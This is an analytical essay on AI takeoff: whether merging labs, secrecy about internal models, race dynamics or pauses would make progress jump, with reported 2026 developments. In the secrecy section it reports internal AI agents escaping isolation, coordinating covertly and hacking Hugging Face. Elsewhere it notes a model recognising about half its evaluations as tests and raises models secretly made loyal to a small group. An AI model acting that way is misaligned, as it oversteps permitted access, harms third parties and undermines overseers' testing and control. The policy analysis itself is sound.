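Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency is δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β), where C is compute, A is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5, multiplying C by 5 multiplies the growth rate by about 2.2 at every level of software efficiency, so each doubling takes less than half as long. But r, which is λ divided by β, doesn't change, because neither λ nor β depends on C.

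The table assumes that one laboratory's first doubling after full automation takes six months, and that the five laboratories shared nothing before they merged.

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings: one laboratory | Ten doublings: merged | Time to infinity: one laboratory | Time to infinity: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 7% longer | 7.0 years | 3.1 years | Never | Never |
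| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 5.0 years | 2.2 years | Never | Never |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 1.7 years | 7.5 years | 3.3 years |

So pooling can hasten a runaway loop but can't create one unless it changes λ or β. In the first row, the merged project gets a long and valuable burst of progress but no explosion, because its progress fades just as a single laboratory's would. Its doubling time lengthens back to six months after nearly four years, by which point software has improved about 3,000-fold.

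Extra compute could matter more if experiments are the bottleneck. If experiments have to be almost as large as the biggest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a merged project could run five times as many, but only if it didn't use its extra chips to build bigger models.

A merger might also change λ or β. Ending duplication between the five laboratories is a one-time gain, and it raises λ only if the project also gets better at dividing up work each time its workforce grows. If λ rose from 0.45 to 0.55 while β stayed at 0.5, r would go from 0.9 to 1.1, and the loop would accelerate instead of fading. But if everyone in the merged project follows the same approach, good ideas may run out sooner, which would raise β. With λ at 0.55, a β of 0.6 would bring r back down to 0.92.

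Nobody knows which change would be larger. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how parallelisable AI research is, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating this with agents from several companies, first separately and then together, would come closer to testing a merger.

### Bureaucracy, sameness and lost competition

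In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Davidson say a merger could slow research because a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. They find it unclear whether these losses would outweigh the gain from pooled compute.

Some readers of their note thought a merger would more likely slow AI down. One argued that the speed of research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to fix failed training runs and which ideas to pursue, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might still make less progress than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-run one can take the lead, whereas a single project depends on whatever management it has.

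As a rough illustration, suppose laboratories with equal resources differ in productivity along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. The best of five is then about 35 per cent more productive than the average. If the merged project is only as well run as the average laboratory, its 2.2-fold gain over the leader shrinks to 1.7. Bureaucracy would have to reduce its output by a further 40 per cent to eliminate the remaining gain. With λ at 0.2, average management alone would eliminate nearly all of the gain.

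Losing variety matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. If five laboratories each try a different idea with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If a merged project backs only the two most popular ideas, the chance falls to 36 per cent. The merged project could back all five, as the Manhattan Project often backed rival methods, but its managers would have to keep funding ideas that most of their colleagues expected to fail.

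Readers disagreed about nuclear fusion as an example. One said that progress became very slow after the field concentrated on a single type of reactor. Another replied that fusion was probably just hard, and that the difficulty had caused the field to concentrate on one type.

Using AIs as researchers may make the problem worse. Trammell points out that copies of the same model share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than "an Einstein and a Bohr". Rival companies now train different models, and a merged project would lose some of that variety if it used only the best one for research. However, Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

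Competition also pushes companies to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, and a single project would lose that incentive. This could slow growth in compute as well as ideas, because sales help pay for chips. If competing laboratories would have kept quadrupling their compute every year but the merged project only tripled its own, its 3.5-fold head start over OpenAI would be gone in a little over four years. If its compute only doubled each year, the head start would last less than two years.

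A project could avoid some of these losses by centralising only part of the work. Forethought describes a project that would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would pool compute for the largest training runs while leaving several companies to compete on the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

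### A step, a steeper slope or a slowdown

Merging the projects would most likely cause a single step, which happens if the merged project uses its combined chips for one large training run. Sharing the laboratories' secrets could make the step larger. If each of the five has private methods that make its software 20 per cent more efficient, and all of these methods work together, gaining the other four sets would roughly double each laboratory's efficiency. That would equal about five months of software progress at the recent pace. The project can't repeat either gain, because it has no more rivals to absorb.

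The slope would become steeper as well only if the laboratories had been duplicating a lot of work and the merged project could coordinate everyone it took on. If publications, departing staff and copied products had already made each laboratory 1.7 times as productive as an isolated one, a merged project with average management would be no faster than the separate laboratories had been, and any added bureaucracy would make it slower. A merger could therefore produce a better model within a year but slow AI progress over the following decade.

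Progress might also come in larger steps without being any faster. If five equally good laboratories each release a model every five months, at evenly spaced times, the best available model improves every month. A single project that advanced at the same overall pace and released a model every five months would deliver five months of progress each time.

Pooling would fall far short of even a moderate jump as AI Impacts defines it, which is ten years of progress at once. With compute growing fourfold a year, ten years of growth would take about a million times as much compute. At the end of 2025, all the AI chips running in the world had at most about nine times the computing power OpenAI was using.

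## Does secrecy make steady progress look like a jump from outside?

Merging laboratories would probably produce one modest step in capability, but the step could look much larger from outside. Outsiders mostly judge a laboratory by the models it releases, so a developer that improves steadily but rarely releases anything will seem to advance in leaps.

### One release a year

Suppose a laboratory's best model scores 100 points in January and gains a point every month. If the laboratory releases each monthly version, the public sees 101, then 102, then 103. If it releases nothing for a year, the public sees the score jump from 100 to 112 the following January. In both cases, the staff see a gain of one point a month.

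If a developer reveals twelve months of steady progress after twelve months of secrecy, its progress hasn't jumped. Only outsiders who assumed that work had stalled would be surprised. But if the work sped up in secret, even outsiders who projected the earlier rate over those twelve months would infer a jump that the staff never saw.

After a real jump, nobody has experience with the intermediate systems because nobody built them. When secrecy makes steady progress look like a jump, those systems exist and employees may have used them for months. The company could prevent the surprise by telling people about them.

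### Why the surprise matters anyway

Suppose a bank's security team can improve its defences by two points a month, but only after seeing what the latest AI can do. With monthly releases, each new model puts the team one point behind, and it catches up in half a month. A yearly release puts it 12 points behind, and it needs six months to catch up. The team spends half the year behind in either case, but its average gap during that time is twelve times larger with yearly releases. Attackers who get the new model have the same advantage whether the laboratory built it gradually or overnight.

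A government that relies on the public score will also base its decisions on old information. Rivals may underestimate the laboratory's lead, then react to the release as they would to a breakthrough.

Unreleased models can also affect outsiders directly. Chan and colleagues describe an incident during an OpenAI test of the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 internal AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use versions internally that comply with any request, and may let them run code or start training runs.

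### How rivals force models into the open

Competition normally limits how long a company can hide its progress. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched a similar product, ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the public still saw what such a system could do.

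A sole developer has less to lose by delaying the release of its most advanced systems. Forethought points out that a single project would not have to sell them to keep up with competitors. It could keep selling older models, because its customers would have no better alternative. A project with government funding might not need customers.

How long secrecy is likely to hide progress depends on how far behind the nearest outside competitor is. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If all the American laboratories merged, the time before somebody else released a comparable model might grow from a few months to as much as a year. It could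 be longer if Chinese developers also stopped releasing their best models.

Competition also doesn't force leading companies to release their best models when they all have the same reason to hold back. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests two such reasons. A company may gain more by using its best model to automate its own research than by selling it, and it may want to keep the model away from rivals. A large gap between internal and public models could therefore develop even if no companies merge.

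### Gradual release as a policy

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for frequent releases. It thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Developers would also learn from how people used each version. OpenAI wanted to avoid giving society only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race.

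A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, tied the policy to a view of takeoff. OpenAI said it at first withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. On that view, people can only practise for AGI by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, whereas if progress is continuous, each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already a gradual approach.

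In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from gradual release for models that are very good at hacking. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI was planning to give a similar model to only a few companies. In June, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

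With partial releases like Astra's, the public can see smooth progress in most abilities but a sudden jump in hacking ability when the company lifts its restrictions. Anthropic has since gone further, disclosing in late November that it was delaying its next training run and holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's existing products had continued to ship on schedule.

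### How wide is the gap now?

Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the gap between their best internal models and their best public ones. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and these accounts don't give the size of the gap in months.

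Some of the surprise over AI's mathematical results that month came from this gap. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders saw the proof before they could test the model.

Mythos gives a rough idea of the gap's size. Amodei has said that Anthropic held it back from February to June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. At the pace METR found at Anthropic this autumn, the company's index would rise about 9 points in four months. Mythos Preview looked like a jump because it exceeded the company's earlier trend by 5.8 points, so a delay of the same length would now hide a larger step.

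In August, Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and that staff use both heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, but Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed gains in ability.

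There is more data on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The estimated lag therefore depends on how one converts points into time.

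The lag of open models also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

Epoch AI compares only released models, so its estimate of how far open-weight models lag leaves out any lead that companies keep to themselves. If the best internal model is four months ahead of the best public model, and open-weight models are four months behind the best public model, then people who rely on open-weight models are eight months behind the frontier.

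### The case for holding models back

Anthropic had a strong reason to withhold Mythos Preview. The head of its testing team told Axios that the model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to find, and could write the code to exploit them. Releasing such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, and attackers may need only one unfixed flaw.

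Companies can reduce this risk by giving defenders early access. If the bank's security team could privately use each monthly version, it would be ready for the public release. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that this lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital or a foreign government might not get early access.

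Releases can also help rivals catch up. Competitors can test a released model, train their own systems on its answers, or learn that something is possible. Amodei held Claude back in 2022 partly to avoid setting off a race. The release of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and alerted regulators to the risks of advanced AI. Frequent releases may therefore make progress look smoother from outside while also speeding it up.

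OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Developers of closed models have a commercial interest in such warnings because they stand to benefit if open-weight models face more scrutiny (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

Releasing a model carries risks, but so does keeping it secret, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

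### Reporting progress without releasing models

Companies can tell governments about a model without giving the public access to it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on the following:

- how much of the research AI does, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how the company decides to expand its internal use of AI, and how people supervise that use
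- incidents involving internal systems.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or that auditors could work inside the companies, as US government inspectors already do at nuclear plants. They think the strictest requirements should probably apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of automated AI research, or above some threshold of ability.

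Monthly reports would have shown a government the imaginary laboratory's climb from 100 to 112 as it happened. But a confidential report wouldn't give the bank's security team any practice with the new models, so reporting can replace only part of what gradual release provides.

Existing rules fall well short of these proposals. Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a proposed federal law, as they stood in January 2026. Both state laws require large developers to send regulators quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Regulators have no independent way to check these summaries, which need not include the underlying test results. Both laws also call for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word.

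In Europe, companies must give regulators a detailed report when they place a model on the market. For models they only use internally, they mainly provide a general description of their safety procedures. The American federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the developer made the model available outside the company.

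Gradual improvement can also go unreported, because companies largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to trigger a new assessment or disclosure. If each month's one-point gain seems too small to count, a model could improve by 12 points in a year without triggering either. Kwon and Casper suggest tying the rules to what a model does, such as work the company depends on, but regulators would find this hard to verify without trusting the company's own account. A limit on the total computing power a model uses would be easier to check, but it might not track the risk closely.

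Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle commercial secrets, though doing so for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff.

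## Could one project slow down more easily than several rivals?

A developer without competitors could enlarge its models in small steps, spend months testing each one, and stop if something went wrong, because nobody would overtake it. This is the main argument that centralisation makes a jump less likely. It depends on the project really having no rivals and on the people in charge wanting to go slowly.

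### How rivals trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

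A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The answer depends on what the teams know. If none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. If they all know every team's capability, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team, so a smaller lead means less caution. With e at 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

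The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams raise the danger here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by planning to cut corners. Knowing rivals' progress also raises the danger, because teams that are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Public reports on AI progress could therefore raise the danger in a way that confidential reports to a regulator would not.

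Both results have exceptions. When μ and enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also help if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

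By the model's logic, a single team with no rivals would choose complete safety, and there would be no danger. But this assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can achieve complete safety. A real developer might take every precaution it knew of and still fail.

### What the model assumes about the prize

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that only the winner's AI counts. In practice, a company whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's may still earn a great deal, which would make enmity (e) much lower. In the table, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 among five teams makes them at least as safe as merging them into two teams whose enmity stays at 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but also building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

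The model also doesn't represent time passing, so teams can't pause to see how their rivals respond, or sign an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Its connection with jumps is indirect, because it measures the risk of disaster and not the size of each advance. But a team in a hurry has a reason to build the largest AI model it can afford, while an unhurried team can build several intermediate sizes first.

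### A merged Western project would still have a rival

The time a leader can spend on safety without losing its place depends on its lead over the nearest rival it doesn't control. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, which fits Dario Amodei's description of the field. Alone, the company could pause for two months and keep its lead. If all the American companies merged, they could pause for nine. But a law that made every American company pause would also allow nine months, without a merger.

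In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that regulation could restrain several Western projects. They add that teams within a single project might race one another. They also argue that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it, because rivals have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect is unclear, though their best guess is that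 the two countries would race harder.

The merged project might also be politically unable to use its lead to slow down. If a government created it to beat China, officials would have trouble explaining why it should stop when it was close to succeeding. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Slowing down at home could lengthen the lead in another way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies train their systems partly on the output of American models. If American companies slowed down, even without merging, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal.

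### Who could stop a single project?

Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A sole developer could keep its most capable systems for itself. It would probably work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, since those companies would have to share one president's attention. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody had secretly trained its models to be loyal to a small group. In the worst case, that group could use the models to seize permanent control of the country.

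Lawmakers could try to prevent this by letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition because a government could later repeal them. A company with rivals has to keep serving its customers whatever the policy is.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, has a similar objection. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He accepts that the risks are real, but says the same was true of Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and of the terrorists the National Security Agency was tracking when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In both cases, he writes, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it in hindsight. He also doubts that centralised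 development would ever lead to a decentralised future.

These are reasons to fear what a single project might do with its power, and they would apply even if it slowed down perfectly. Having many developers doesn't solve the problem of pace either. Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak has since written that keeping people in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

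### The case for many developers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that having many AIs gives people repeated chances at alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. If many AIs share power, developers can learn from the faults of the first one and replace it with something better, but if one AI takes control of everything, its builders have to align it correctly the first time. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, but after a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, they had methods that worked reasonably well.

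Millidge also expects less racing in such a world, because a company that is a few months behind would lose some market share but could carry on. Other AIs could contain an AI that went wrong, much as societies restrain criminals, unless attacking turned out to be far easier than defending.

A sole developer could also learn by trial and error if it built a series of gradually improving models. Having several developers adds protection against one developer's mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee small steps. The calmer competition Millidge describes also requires that nobody can turn a short lead into control of the world. He says this becomes possible if an AI that improves itself can double its abilities much faster than its rivals can catch up. He leans towards thinking this won't happen, partly because training a successor takes three to six months, about as long as a typical lead. If training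 became much faster, the same companies would be competing for the kind of prize Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Millidge acknowledges the further objection that competition can wear down restraint even if everyone starts with good intentions. An AI that devotes some of its effort to helping people may lose ground to one that devotes everything to expansion. AI companies face a similar pressure today. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that each week a company holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

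In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks companies can also push one another to be more careful. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

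### How much rivals slowed down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of automated AI research. It warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 people signed, from every leading American AI company, and that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Fist and Khan think the government should prepare now, starting with measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

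The two companies then slowed down a little by themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the competitive disadvantage real, and said it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Rodriguez says the pause lasted a few weeks and came after OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests.

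Anthropic's delay is about as long. In late November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. WPXI reports that he called six weeks substantial because the American companies are so close to one another. This matches the race model's result that a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

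Outsiders can't check how much time Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October filing. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The delay may also achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, dangerous capabilities are delayed by only about a twentieth of the six weeks.

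### Rules for everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believes they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He also warns that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

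His November essay proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait itself.

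A waiting period delays progress more than a late training run does because it applies again to every new model. Lifland's figures assume that companies observe it even for small improvements:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |

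The rule would also set a minimum length for each round of AI improving AI, which by Ord's theorem rules out a singularity. It wouldn't limit how much better each new model was than the last. Even the longer waiting period would delay development by far less than the year or two Amodei wanted, unless regulators extended it, as his proposal would allow.

Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

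In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Free Press Journal reports that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

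Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected to this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own history supports the first point, since its models improved greatly for nearly three years while their loss hardly changed. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Publishing such figures shows rivals how close they are, which can raise the danger in the race model, but companies can't enforce a common limit without sharing some measurements.

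The AI Futures Project's July report, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. It thus combines a very long slowdown with less centralisation. The plan begins with a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting politics aside to a fairy tale.

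Governments have shown little interest in such a deal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. If Chinese officials see even a slowdown as a bid for dominance, they would probably find a merged American project more threatening.

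### Would a pause store up a jump?

A slowdown could also make progress more abrupt once it ends. Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for two years, but factories keep making chips. If the compute available for the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year, a developer will have 16 times as much when the ban ends. Researchers will also keep improving algorithms with small experiments. If software efficiency triples every year, each chip will do nine times as much useful work. The first developer to use both gains at once could train a model with 144 times the effective compute of the largest model trained before the ban.

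This isn't a jump by AI Impacts' formula, because developers would have made the same gain over the same two years without a ban. But under a ban, developers wouldn't build the models in between, so even their own staff would have no experience with them, and safety methods could fail as badly as after a true jump.

OpenAI's steep fall in pretraining loss in 2026 is a partial example, if ideas and unused compute had built up during the stall before it. But OpenAI didn't stall on purpose, and it kept improving its models in other ways throughout.

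The 144-fold figure is probably too high, because a ban could slow the growth of both compute and ideas. Companies buy many of their chips to train bigger models, and would order fewer if they couldn't use them for that. If available compute grew by only 50 per cent a year, it would be 2.25 times as large after two years, instead of 16 times. But demand for existing AI might keep chip orders high. Semafor's article argues that today's models could support years of economic growth if companies built more data centres. Developers could use those data centres for training when the ban ended, so anyone who promises rapid economic growth during a pause can't also count on a shortage of chips.

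How quickly ideas accumulate during a ban on larger training runs depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers must test new algorithms on models nearly as large as the biggest ones, many ideas would go untested. If small experiments are enough, ideas would accumulate almost as fast as before. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell from their data which is right. If software efficiency also grew by only 50 per cent a year, the first model after the ban would have about five times the effective compute of the last, or roughly eight months of progress at the old pace. Limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to capability thresholds, would slow the build-up of ideas more directly than a ban on large training runs alone.

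Governments could also lift the ban gradually. Suppose they let developers double the size of the largest run every three months while available compute kept growing fourfold a year. Developers would take two years to use up the surplus and would build eight increasingly large models along the way. A sole developer could adopt this schedule by itself, provided that no foreign rival was close behind. If several companies were competing, each would gain by being the first to use the whole surplus, so governments would have to enforce the schedule when the incentive to break it was strongest.

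## Does believing that a jump is inevitable help to cause it?

A government that thinks a jump will happen whatever it does has little reason to enforce a slowdown, and may decide that its own country should get there first. If enough governments and companies reason this way, they could help to cause the jump they expect. For this to happen, belief in a jump would have to make developers race, and racing would have to make progress discontinuous as well as faster. The first condition is easier to defend than the second.

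### The argument that nobody can stop it

The best-known argument for inevitability comes from Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that bans it only ensures somebody else gets it first. Progress would therefore continue, in his view, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He also expected competition to undermine safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than machines without them.

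Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which some people treat as another proof of inevitability, describes a smooth curve up to 2045. Anyone who thinks progress must follow that curve should therefore expect no jump.

Noah Smith took up Vinge's argument in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. He reasons that if an intelligence explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level of ability, slowing progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe people could organise one. He thinks they could manage a slowdown if frightened enough.

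These arguments give better reasons to expect continued progress than to expect a jump, because a company that gains from every advance has a reason to build the small ones as well as the large ones. Vinge's argument also assumes that a ban would be easy to evade. But today's largest training runs need enormous data centres, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If governments agreed to ban large runs, inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could for a ban on writing a certain kind of program.

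For these dates, Smith assumes that a slowdown would delay the curve without changing its shape, but some measures would change the shape. For instance, Ord's theorem implies that a compulsory wait between models would rule out a singularity, though growth could still be very fast.

Vinge was less fatalistic than his most quoted sentence suggests. He added that "we are the initiators" and that people were free to set the initial conditions so that events turned out less badly. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters but nobody can be sure which push is right.

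### Prophecies that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described beliefs that are false at first but lead people to act in ways that make them true. His main illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predictions about nature don't work like this, since a forecast of when Halley's comet will return has no effect on its orbit.

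Merton's example of war is closer to AI. Two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Afterwards, those who predicted the war can cite it as proof that they were right.

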